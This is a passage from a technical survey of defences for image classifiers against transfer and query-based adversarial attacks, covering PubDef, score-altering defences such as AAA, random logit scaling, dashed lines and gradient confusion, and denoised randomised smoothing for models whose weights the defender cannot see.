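The paper's text gives 62.3% for ImageNet instead of 63.0%. Training with equal weight on all attacks produced 62.3%, with a clean accuracy of 78.5%, while the DynamicLoss training rule produced the figures in the table. The text describes equal weights as the rule used for ImageNet, so 62.3% is the result for the method as described and 63.0% is the best result among the six rules. The version that Sitawarin and colleagues published in 2024 still contains both numbers. The difference hardly affects the comparison with adversarial training, where the gap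 is 26 or 27 points.

The comparison is also limited in its choice of adversarially trained models, which are the best public ones with the same architecture as PubDef. On ImageNet, this is a ResNet-50 with 63.0% clean accuracy. Larger robust models would have provided a harder test. The attacker must also use one public model and one algorithm for the whole dataset. It would probably fool the defence more often if it could submit several versions of each image, made from different models.

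Of the 264 attacks, PubDef trained on only three or four, all PGD. On CIFAR10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the strongest attack it had trained on and 88.6% under the strongest of all 264. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that PubDef generalises because the attacks resemble one another. Perturbations computed on different public models with the same kind of robust training had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.24, whereas random directions in 3,072 dimensions would be almost perpendicular. About 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation within such a group, but this is limited evidence of similarity because each group contained only 44 attacks, which could span at most 44 directions. For models with ordinary training the similarity was 0.04, yet PubDef resisted attacks computed on them too.

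The choice of public models to train on mattered a great deal. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted them into four groups by how their creators had trained them, and used one from each. Leaving out a group had these effects on CIFAR10:

| Group left out of training | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% |
| Robust to a limit on each pixel | 80.6% |
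| Robust to a limit on Euclidean length | 60.1% |
| Robust to image corruption, such as blur | 56.9% |

In each case the strongest attack came from the missing group. Without either of the last two groups, PubDef did worse than adversarial training, at 68.8%. Adding models from groups already included raised robust accuracy by only about one point. The defence therefore generalises well to new models and algorithms but, like the attackers' substitutes, poorly to some new kinds of training.

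### When the attacker does more than PubDef assumes

An attacker limited to public models can still combine them. Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles of four models each, but the strongest ensemble attack, which left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy, was weaker than the strongest single-model attack. They left more sophisticated combinations to future work.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, describe an attack that takes little extra computation. At each step, it draws four models at random from a set of 20 public ImageNet models. Across eight targets, the average success rate of a basic gradient attack rose from 72.6% with the same four models at every step to 88.4% with random draws. On two targets that had ensemble adversarial training, an older defense related to PubDef, the success rates rose from 78.3% to 93.6% and from 69.1% to 89.6%.

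Yang and colleagues cite PubDef but do not test it. Their attack also changed colour values by up to 16/255, a generous limit, so their results don't show how well PubDef would perform. The results suggest that testing against three ensembles of four models is not enough to rule out a stronger ensemble attack. All the PubDef results above come from the group that created it.

Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could train a private substitute and perhaps bypass the defence. They tested only the mildest version of this attack. They had trained some of the 24 models themselves, one for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100, because suitable public ones were hard to find. All five had ordinary training, and PubDef resisted attacks from them about as well as attacks from the public models.

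A second PubDef model would probably be a more dangerous substitute. The code and the public models are available to anyone, so an attacker with suitable training data could train one the same way. White-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so the attacker could easily find adversarial examples for the copy. The reported tests don't cover whether those examples would also fool the original, but the evidence on matching substitutes, including the earlier results for a copy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network, suggests that they would.

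A more immediate weakness of PubDef is that it withstands query attacks less well than adversarial training does. With 1,000 queries per image, the Square Attack reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. On ImageNet the figures were 32.3% and 57.6%. A label-only attack with 1,000 queries on CIFAR10 needed an average change of 0.047 per colour value to fool PubDef, compared with 0.154 for the adversarially trained network.

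PubDef relies on other measures to stop such attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested one, adding random noise to every input. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 with and without noise of standard deviation 0.02.

| Defence | Noise | Clean | Square Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | No | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
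| PubDef | No | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| None | Yes | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | Yes | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef is about one point more robust than adversarial training. But the noise lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by 7.2 points and hardly affects that of the adversarially trained network, so PubDef's lead shrinks from 10.8 points to 3.9. With half as much noise, PubDef keeps a lead of 7.4 points but is slightly less robust to 1,000 queries than adversarial training (75.6% against 76.5%).

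The limit of 1,000 queries also makes the noise look more effective. In BlackboxBench, where attackers had up to 100,000 queries, noise did little to lower their success rates. Sitawarin and colleagues' conference slides list better defences against sophisticated query attacks as future work.

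## Returning scores that mislead a query attacker

The noise that Sitawarin and colleagues added to PubDef's inputs distorts an attacker's measurements without changing the model. A defender can also deliberately mislead the attacker by using a small program to replace the true scores in each answer with others that keep the same predicted label and stay fairly close to the originals. An honest user should hardly notice the change, but an attacker who compares scores should search in the wrong direction.

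Such a defence makes adversarial examples harder to find for an attacker who uses scores, but it doesn't remove any of them. The protection therefore depends on how the attacker searches. The defender has to choose a rule for altering scores first, and attackers can then adapt their search to it.

### Adding noise

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, pointed out that query attacks assume each answer corresponds exactly to the input they sent. A little random noise on every input breaks that assumption. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the same idea. Suppose the attacker estimates a slope with a step $\mu u$, and the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise $\nu v_1$ and $\nu v_2$ to the two inputs. If the loss $f$ is roughly linear at this scale, with gradient $g$, the attacker gets

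$$\frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu} \approx g\cdot u + \frac{\nu}{\mu}\,g\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants, and the second is noise. With Gaussian $u$, the noise is typically $\sqrt{2}\,\nu/\mu$ times as large as the slope. When $\nu = \mu$, the noise is 1.4 times the slope, but it falls to 0.45 times the slope if the attacker sends each query ten times and averages the answers.

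The attacker can also take longer steps, but these make the estimate worse in other ways. When Qin and colleagues raised $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the share of images on which NES failed rose from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender cannot raise $\nu$ freely either, because noisy inputs lower the model's accuracy on clean images. At $\nu = \mu = 0.01$, NES still succeeded almost every time. Fine-tuning the model on noisy images lets the defender use more noise.

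Their theorem gives an upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs, and this bound grows with $(\nu/\mu + \sqrt{2}/2)^2$. Raising the noise $\nu$ from zero to $\mu$ multiplies the bound by about six. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a defender needs a lower bound, since an attack may still need few queries when the upper bound rises.

Boundary defence instead adds noise to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds it to the network's hidden layers. All of these defences sometimes change the predicted label.

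### Reversing the slope

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, replaced noise with deliberate misdirection. Their defence, AAA, works on the margin $\ell$, the difference between the two highest logits. An attacker tries to push it below zero. AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau = 6$ and reverses the order within each one. If $a$ is the midpoint of the interval that contains $\ell$, the defence aims to report

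$$\tilde\ell = 2a - \ell.$$

A true margin of 5 is returned as 1, and a true margin of 4 is returned as 2. An attacker who reduces the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the returned margin rise, and a search that accepts only improvements rejects the change. The predicted label stays the same because positive margins stay positive.

The program then adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps to bring them close to both this margin and a well-calibrated confidence. (A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence.) The two aims can conflict, since a reported margin of 1 limits the top probability to at most $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, whatever the model's original confidence. Calibration still improved on average, with the calibration error of a CIFAR10 network falling from 3.52% to 2.46%, but the network took 14% longer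 per image.

After 2,500 queries of the Square Attack, with changes of up to 8/255, that network kept 80.59% accuracy. An adversarially trained network kept 67.44%, and the undefended one 0.09%. Adding AAA to the adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under this attack to 80.13%.

An attacker who guesses what AAA does can reverse the search and keep changes that raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues tested this with a reversed Square Attack, which cut accuracy after 100 queries from 81.36% to 57.31%. They then designed a second version in which the reported margin follows a sine wave around the true one. This version kept more than 76% accuracy against attacks that always sought a higher margin and attacks that tried both directions.

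That held until attackers began changing direction during an attack. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, tested an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, so it climbs out of each dip and descends again on the far side. It succeeded against the sine version 81.42% of the time, compared with 45.80% for the ordinary Square Attack, but successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115. Fu and colleagues describe nearly the same tactic.

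The AAA paper argued that real attackers would not know about the defence and would need many queries and much effort to work it out. That argument relies on the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs warned against, and an attacker does not need to know much about the defence to try a tactic as simple as reversing direction when stuck.

### Multiplying the logits by a random number

Dashtbani and colleagues propose a defence that takes one line of code. For each query, it draws a random number $m$, for example between 0.5 and 10, and multiplies all the logits by it. If classes $i$ and $j$ had probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the reported ones satisfy

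$$\frac{\tilde p_i}{\tilde p_j} = \Big(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\Big)^m.$$

A ratio above 1 stays above 1 for every positive $m$, so the class ranking and accuracy don't change. The attacker sees the top score rise and fall for reasons unrelated to its perturbation.

On a CIFAR10 network with 10,000 queries per image, the Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 59.85% for the narrower range of $m$ and to 43.05% for the wider one, which went up to 1,000. Averaging ten answers per step helped the attacker less than it did against input noise. In a separate test with at most 1,000 steps, averaging raised the success rate from 40% to 55% for the narrower range and from 36% to 43% for the wider one. Against input noise, it raised the rate from 57% to 83%.

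Averaging may not be the best response, however. In the paper's threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, and scaling leaves the ratios of their differences unchanged. AutoAttack's scale-free loss would therefore have the same value for every $m$, and an attacker could compute it from a single query. If the service returned rounded probabilities, a large $m$ would hide the smaller probabilities and make the loss harder to compute. The published adaptive tests don't include a scale-free loss.

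With the wide range, the defence comes close to returning no scores at all. The calibration error rose from 2.68% to 4.48%, almost equal to the network's error rate of 4.47%, as happens when a model reports nearly 100% confidence in every answer, right or wrong. On ImageNet, the Square Attack's successes against the wide range took only 14 queries on average, which suggests that it mostly succeeded with its first few guesses or not at all.

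### Dashed lines

AAA's weakness is that its reported margin changes smoothly over long stretches, so an attacker can find out which way it slopes. The defence of Fu and colleagues breaks it into short pieces instead. It also uses intervals of length $\tau = 6$. If $r$ is the distance of the true margin from the lower end of its interval, the reported margin is that lower end plus one of

$$\text{high: } 1.8 + 0.7r \qquad\qquad \text{low: } 1.8 - 0.3r.$$

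The branch depends on $r$ and alternates about 25 times across each interval. With the published settings, a true margin of 5 becomes 0.3, one of 4.9 becomes 5.2, and one of 4 becomes 0.6. A real improvement looks like an improvement on the high branch but like a setback on the low branch, and every low value lies below every high one. An attacker that minimises will therefore eventually land on the low branch and reject everything nearby. An attacker that maximises gets stuck on the high branch in the same way.

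For a randomised version that picks the high branch with probability $p$ at each query, a theorem limits the success rate of an ordinary greedy attack, even with unlimited queries, to

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor},$$

if each step changes the true margin by less than $\epsilon$ and the original margin is at least $\tau$. With $p = 0.5$, $\tau = 6$ and $\epsilon = 1$, this is about 3%. The measured success rates against that version were between 10% and 30%, so real attacks evidently don't meet the conditions. Some images start with small margins, and the Square Attack's first changes are large.

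Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed version because repeated queries defeat the random one. An attacker only has to send the same input until it has seen both values, and can then follow the high branch. They say this takes five queries on average when both branches are equally likely, but it takes three.

The table gives accuracy under whichever of four versions of the Square Attack did the most damage. Each version had 2,500 queries and attacked ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly. The last row gives an undefended network's accuracy against the version that uses simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate. That version was the most effective of the four against the dashed-line defence.

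| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Input noise, $\nu = 0.02$ | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| AAA, linear | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AAA, sine | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed lines | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |
| None, annealing only | 58.1% | 61.5% | 78.0% |

None of the four versions averages repeated answers, so the figures for input noise are probably too high. More seriously, annealing (the last row) does only slightly worse against the dashed lines than against no defence. The defence therefore works mainly by forcing the attacker to use a weak search, and a better search that tolerates misleading answers could lower the figures a lot.

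The pairing of Fu and colleagues' dashed-line defence with annealing is not quite the Nash equilibrium they call it. In their own WideResNet-50 results, a defender facing annealing does slightly better with linear AAA, at 61.9%. But an attacker who sees linear AAA can switch tactics and bring it down to 22.2%, so the dashed-line defence is the better choice for a defender who must commit first. Defenders do commit first in practice, so the recommendation stands without the equilibrium.

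### Choosing scores with the model's own gradients

All the defences so far ignore how the model's scores depend on the input. The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) uses that information. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. GCD comes from the same university as random scaling, and the two papers share an author.

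Let $p$ be the true probabilities, $i$ the top class and $j$ the runner-up. The attacker wants to reduce the lead $f = p_i - p_j$. GCD reports other probabilities $\tilde p$, so the attacker sees the lead $\tilde f = \tilde p_i - \tilde p_j$ and estimates its gradient. The defence looks for the answer that solves

$$\min_{\tilde p}\; \nabla_x f(x)\cdot \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p-\tilde p\|_1 \le \xi.$$

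The norm adds up the absolute changes to all the probabilities. If the product of the two gradients is positive, an attacker who follows the exposed gradient makes progress. If it is zero, small steps achieve nothing, and if it is negative they make the model more confident in the right answer.

The exposed gradient depends on how the reported scores change from one input to the next, and so on answers that GCD has not chosen yet. Javeri and colleagues get round this by assuming that the reported logits respond to the input exactly as the true ones do. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the logits with respect to the input. Let $a$ hold the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the logits, and $b(\tilde p)$ those of $\tilde f$. By the chain rule,

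$$\nabla_x f = Ja, \qquad \nabla_x \tilde f \approx J\,b(\tilde p),$$

and the objective becomes

$$(Ja)\cdot(J\,b(\tilde p)) = q\cdot b(\tilde p), \qquad q = J^\top J a.$$

Each entry of the vector $q$ measures how fast one class's logit rises as the input moves in the direction that increases the true lead. GCD computes $q$ for each query, then searches numerically for the $\tilde p$ that makes $q \cdot b(\tilde p)$ smallest within the distortion limit. It rescales the result to sum to 1. If a different class now has the highest score, GCD swaps that score with the original top class's score to restore the label.

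The paper describes this last problem as aligning $b$ with a target, $-\alpha q$, and reports that the size of $\alpha$ made no difference in experiments. This is expected, because multiplying an objective by a positive factor does not change where its minimum is.

### Why two classes are not enough

The paper's equation (14) gives the derivatives in $b$. Written in terms of the reported lead, they are

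$$b_i = \tilde p_i(1-\tilde f), \qquad b_j = -\tilde p_j(1+\tilde f), \qquad b_k = -\tilde p_k \tilde f \;\text{ for every other class } k.$$

With only two classes, let the reported probabilities be $s$ and $1-s$, so that $\tilde f = 2s - 1$. Then

$$b = 2s(1-s)\,(1,-1).$$

The true derivatives have the same form with the true probability $t$ in place of $s$, so

$$\nabla_x\tilde f \approx \frac{s(1-s)}{t(1-t)}\,\nabla_x f.$$

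The factor is never negative, so under GCD's approximation the exposed gradient cannot change direction. The defence can at best shrink it by reporting more confidence. With $t = 0.7$ and the limit $\xi = 0.5$ that Javeri and colleagues use, $s$ can go up to 0.95, which should make the exposed gradient 23% as long as the true one.

In this example, an attacker would not see the gradient shrink. The reported probability is 0.25 above the true one for every nearby input, so this offset cancels when the attacker subtracts two answers, leaving the exact gradient at its full length. The approximation misses this because it ignores how $\tilde p$ changes with the input. A two-class GCD would thus show the attacker the true slope near the boundary, but no slope once $t$ exceeds 0.75, where the reported probability is stuck at 1.

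The defence can turn the gradient only if there are at least three classes. The term $b_k$ adds the gradient of logit $k$, multiplied by $-\tilde p_k\tilde f$, to the exposed direction, so moving probability to class $k$ turns that direction. Suppose an input has two features, where the first raises only the logit of class 1 and the second raises only that of class 3. With true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient of the lead is $(0.42, -0.03)$. If the defence reports 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the formula gives $(0.3, -0.15)$, a turn of 22 degrees. The formula still treats class 2 as the runner-up, because the new order isn't available to GCD in advance. An attacker who now measures the lead over class 3 would get $(0.42, -0.39)$, a turn of 39 degrees.

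When the top two classes hold nearly all the probability, the problem is close to the two-class case, and the defence has to move a lot of probability to the other classes to change the attacker's search direction.

### What the theory and the angles explain

Javeri and colleagues prove two theorems about a defender who answers truthfully with probability $\rho$ and misleadingly otherwise. For attacks that estimate gradients, they bound the true gradient that remains after a given number of steps. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the bound grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches zero, and they conclude that the defender should always mislead. But this is an upper bound, and Fu and colleagues' objection to the noise theorem applies here too.

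The theorem on random search is more informative. If the true and exposed gradients differ by an angle $\theta$, an attacker who tries a very short step in a random direction misjudges whether it helps with probability $\theta/180°$. The average angle measured on ten ImageNet photographs was between 24.5° and 84.4°, with many near 50°. On ten CIFAR10 images it was between 25° and 28°. At 27°, the attacker would judge 85% of its steps correctly, and a step against the exposed gradient would still make 89% as much progress as the best step.

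These angles alone can't explain how well the defence works on CIFAR10, where it cuts the Square Attack's success rate by more than two-thirds. Successful attacks there took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. The attack evidently succeeds early or hardly ever, as one would expect if the reported scores are flat or change abruptly, properties that an angle does not measure.

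The approximation's flaw may also affect the angles. In the same measurements, AAA's angles were mostly near zero, and Javeri and colleagues infer that AAA nearly reveals the true direction. Yet its sine version reverses the slope over roughly 40% of each interval, which should produce many angles near 180°. A calculation that assumes the reported logits move with the true ones would miss those reversals.

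### Results with 1,000 queries

The table shows attack success rates against a CIFAR10 ResNet-18. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 0.05 (the $\ell_\infty$ limit) or the whole image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1 (the $\ell_2$ limit). SignHunter searches for the signs of the gradient, and BruSLe changes only a few pixels.

| Defence | Square, $\ell_2$ | Square, $\ell_\infty$ | SignHunter, $\ell_\infty$ | Bandits, $\ell_\infty$ | BruSLe |
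|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.76% | 99.38% | 98.97% | 98.03% | 79.78% |
| Input noise | 24.92% | 80.52% | 66.49% | 41.47% | 82.9% |
| Logit noise | 20.98% | 64.09% | 38.83% | 47.70% | 68.6% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 12.76% | 47.31% | 21.06% | 25.11% | 51.77% |
| AAA, sine | 9.77% | 43.41% | 32.09% | 38.08% | 66.78% |
| GCD | 4.15% | 30.71% | 14.53% | 28.12% | 38.59% |

GCD has the lowest rate in every column except one, and clean accuracy does not change. The comparison uses the narrow range for random scaling, although the wide range was stronger in the earlier tests. It also leaves out the dashed lines.

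On ImageNet the picture is more mixed. To save time, GCD adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 class scores there. On a ResNet-50, AAA had the lowest success rate under the Square Attack with the $\ell_\infty$ limit, at 47.06%. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, GCD came first against both versions of the bandit attack but lost to AAA against three others:

| Attack on ViT-B/16 | AAA, sine | GCD |
|---|---|---|
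| Square, $\ell_\infty$ | 26.74% | 33.83% |
| SignHunter, $\ell_\infty$ | 15.1% | 21.44% |
| Square, $\ell_2$ | 10.9% | 12.38% |

Random scaling did better still in the last of these, at 10.29%.

Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive versions of the Square Attack on ViT-B/16. One averages ten answers per step, and the other is the direction-reversing attack of Dashtbani and colleagues.

| Defence | Averaging | Reversing | Higher of the two |
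|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| GCD | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

Both attacks were designed against other defences, and neither uses any knowledge of how GCD picks its scores. Averaging removes randomness, but GCD has none, so nine of every ten queries give the attacker no new information. Reversing exploits the regular waves of AAA. If the perturbation limit was the same, the ordinary Square Attack, at 33.83%, beat both of them against GCD. Counting it narrows GCD's lead over random scaling to 2.4 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. GCD may well be the strongest of the three defences, but nobody has yet reported an attack designed against it, and AAA also looked strong before it faced one.

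### Attackers who ignore the scores

Zheng and colleagues write a label-only attack as a search for the closest input that the model gets wrong, a problem that involves no scores. AAA, random scaling, the dashed lines and GCD all preserve the predicted label, so they don't change the answers a label-only attacker gets. The papers proposing them acknowledge this limit or restrict their claims to score-based attacks, and several add that label-only attacks take thousands of queries where score-based ones take dozens. An attacker with a large query budget can therefore switch to a label-only attack. Noise on inputs or hidden layers disturbs label-only attacks because it sometimes changes the label, but honest users then get wrong labels too.

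Attacks computed on substitute models are also unaffected, since they don't use the target's scores. The AAA paper calls such attacks unfeasible because they require the target's training data, but in PubDef's tests, attacks computed on public models defeated undefended networks.

Attacks that train a substitute model on the altered scores can also work. One such attack, QueryNet, left the AAA-defended CIFAR10 network with 49.63% accuracy after 2,500 queries, compared with 80.59% under the Square Attack.

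Other defences try to detect the attack by storing past queries and flagging users who send many similar inputs. This works against every attack that makes long runs of queries, including label-only ones, and would easily catch an attacker who repeats one input to average out noise. Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can spread queries over a long period, which forces the defender to store and compare a long history. An attacker with many accounts poses a similar problem.

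### What honest users get

A clinic might send every image with less than 90% confidence to a doctor. Suppose the model is choosing between two diagnoses and has 80% confidence in one. Random scaling with $m$ between 0.5 and 10 reports more than 90% confidence whenever $4^m > 9$, which happens in 89% of queries. The label is as accurate as before, but the doctor rarely sees the image. The dashed lines can instead give confidence that is too low. With two classes, a margin of 5 means 99.3% confidence, but the reported margin of 0.3 means 57%.

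GCD distorts the scores more than the other defences do. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, its average $\ell_1$ distance from the true probabilities was 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. A distance of 0.58 means that 29% of the probability has moved to different classes. This average exceeds GCD's intended limit of 0.5, which the rescaling and swapping after the optimisation can break. GCD's distances ranged from 0.07 to 1.25, so it altered every answer.

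GCD also needs the model's derivatives for every query, whereas AAA, random scaling and the dashed lines use only the scores. Javeri and colleagues put the added time at about 15%. That is surprisingly little, because computing $q$ takes a backward pass and a second pass for the derivatives of the logits, each requiring roughly as much computation as the prediction itself.

Returning only labels would block score-based attacks without misleading anyone, so altered scores are better only for users who can still rely on them. The case is strongest for AAA, which has lower calibration error, but adaptive attacks have also weakened it more than the other defences.

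## Protecting a model whose weights the defender cannot see

A hospital that buys a diagnostic service, or an auditor testing a supplier's model, may want to protect the model against adversarial examples without having its weights. Like a query attacker, such a defender sends inputs and reads answers. It can alter each input before the model receives it, but it cannot retrain the model or change the scores.

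In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) study a defender who cannot see the model's weights. They note that an owner may keep a model secret because its details can reveal training data, and that retraining every model in a large medical collection would be impractical even with access to the weights. Their defence puts a trained denoiser in front of the hidden model and uses randomised smoothing to obtain a guarantee of robustness.

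### A guarantee that needs only labels

Randomised smoothing replaces a single prediction with a vote. The defender adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input $x$, queries the model $f$ with each copy, and returns the most common label, $g(x)$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if the winning label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, the vote cannot change under any perturbation of Euclidean length less than

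$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$.

The two-class case shows why. When the attacker shifts the input by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among models that give the winning label to 90% of the original cloud, that share falls most for a model with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. A shift of length 0.2 lowers its share to 68%, and a shift of 0.32 lowers it to 50%. Any other model that starts at 90% keeps at least as large a share after the same shift.

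The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so the defender needs neither gradients nor scores. It also covers every perturbation within the radius, even if the attacker has the weights. Measuring robustness with PGD cannot guarantee this.

However, the certified perturbations are small. On CIFAR10, a radius of 0.5 guarantees safety against changes of about 2.3/255 to every colour value, well below the 8/255 common in adversarial training. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, the same radius covers a change of a third of one colour level to every value.

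Certificates also take many queries, because the defender must estimate $p_A$ from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is above 93.3%. With $\sigma = 0.25$, this limits the radius to 0.375. With 10,000 copies the limit rises to 0.80, but at the Clarifai price of $2.40 per thousand queries, certifying one image would cost $24.

### Training a denoiser on substitute models

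Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so their smoothing certificates are almost worthless. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) therefore cleans each noisy copy with a denoiser $D_\theta$ before classifying it. The smoothing theorem still applies, with the denoiser and classifier together taking the place of $f$.

The loss for training the denoiser can have two parts:

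$$\|D_\theta(x+\epsilon) - x\|^2 \;+\; \gamma\,\ell\big(f(D_\theta(x+\epsilon)),\, f(x)\big).$$

The first part trains the denoiser to restore the image and does not involve the classifier. The second, the stability loss, penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the cleaned image differently from the original. It uses the classifier's own predictions, so the defender needs no true labels, but minimising it by backpropagation requires a gradient through $f$.

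A defender without the weights can compute this gradient on substitute models. Salman and colleagues used 14 substitutes for a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR10, and a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above the stated radius.

| Defence | CIFAR10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.25 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
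|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without a denoiser | 7% | 3% | 32% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained on substitutes | 45% | 20% | 48% | 31% |
| Denoiser trained through the target | 56% | 41% | 50% | 33% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 59% | 45% | 62% | 52% |

On ImageNet, substitute models worked nearly as well as the target, perhaps because they were closely related to it. Without exact gradients, results on CIFAR10 were up to 21 points lower.

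Salman and colleagues also tested the method on the commercial image services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 photographs and 100 noisy copies of each. Both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing alone. The best were generally those trained with the stability loss on substitute models, which required no queries to the services.

### Exact derivatives in front, estimated ones behind

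Zhang and colleagues object that a defender may not know enough about the hidden model to choose a substitute, especially in a specialised field such as medicine. They estimate the missing gradient from queries. Let $z = D_\theta(x+\epsilon)$ be the denoised image and $\ell(z)$ the stability loss. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}}_{\text{exact}}\;\underbrace{\nabla_z\, \ell(z)}_{\text{estimated}}.$$

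The defender owns the denoiser and can backpropagate through it. Only the second factor, $\nabla_z \ell$, depends on the hidden model, so the number of queries grows with the number of values in the image, regardless of how many weights the denoiser has. The defender first estimates $a \approx \nabla_z \ell$ from queries, then treats $a$ as a constant and backpropagates the scalar $a \cdot z$ to the weights $\theta$. This gives the product of the two factors without storing the large matrix $\partial z/\partial\theta$.

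Suppose the hidden model is the two-feature classifier with weights $(2, -1)$, and it scores the attacked input $(0.6, 1.4)$ at −0.2. The defender's front-end multiplies the second feature by $\theta$, which starts at 1. Raising each feature by 0.1 in turn gives scores of 0 and −0.3, so the estimated gradient is $(2, -1)$. The exact derivative of the front-end's output with respect to $\theta$ is $(0, 1.4)$. Their dot product is −1.4, so lowering $\theta$ raises the score. At $\theta = 0.8$ the score is 0.08, and the prediction is correct again.

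The customer is the defender but can differentiate only the front-end and must query the model $f$. The model's owner can differentiate $f$, so an employee of the owner who attacked the customer would have exact gradients that the customer lacks. This reverses the usual assumption of a white-box defender and a black-box attacker, but the smoothing certificate still holds.

The training problem also has no inner maximisation, because it uses random noise instead of a simulated attacker. This saves queries, since each step of a PGD attack through the hidden model would need another estimated gradient.

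### Reducing the number of directions

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a gradient estimate from 192 random directions has a variance about 16 times the squared length of the gradient. When Zhang and colleagues trained a denoiser with such estimates, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 5.1%, compared with 30.2% when they used exact gradients.

Their solution is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image and reconstruct it. The encoder turns the denoised image into 192 numbers, $u$, and the decoder turns these back into an image for the hidden model. The defender then estimates the gradient of

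$$\ell\big(f(\mathrm{Dec}(u)),\, f(x)\big)$$

with respect to $u$. Changing each of the 192 numbers in turn takes only 193 evaluations and gives a nearly exact gradient.

The defender trained the decoder and could differentiate it, but treats it as part of the hidden model because backpropagating through it would require the gradient at all 3,072 colour values. The encoder needs only the slopes along the 192 directions in which the decoder can change the image, and the defender can measure those directly with queries.

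The defender first trains the autoencoder to reconstruct images, using exact gradients and no queries. It then freezes the decoder and trains the denoiser and encoder together on the loss above. The table shows the results for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR10.

| Defence | Gradient through the hidden model | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | Exact | 71.8% | 51.7% | 30.2% | 11.9% |
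| Denoiser | 192 random directions | 44.8% | 19.2% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Denoiser and autoencoder | Exact | 76.0% | 59.1% | 38.5% | 18.2% |
| Denoiser and autoencoder | 192 random directions | 63.1% | 45.7% | 27.8% | 10.9% |
| Denoiser and autoencoder | 192 coordinates | 72.2% | 54.9% | 35.5% | 16.4% |

The last row shows higher certified accuracy than the first, but the two rows differ in architecture as well as access to the model. With the same architecture, estimating the gradient lowers certified accuracy by two to four points. For a VGG-16 classifier, the drop is less than half a point at all three radii.

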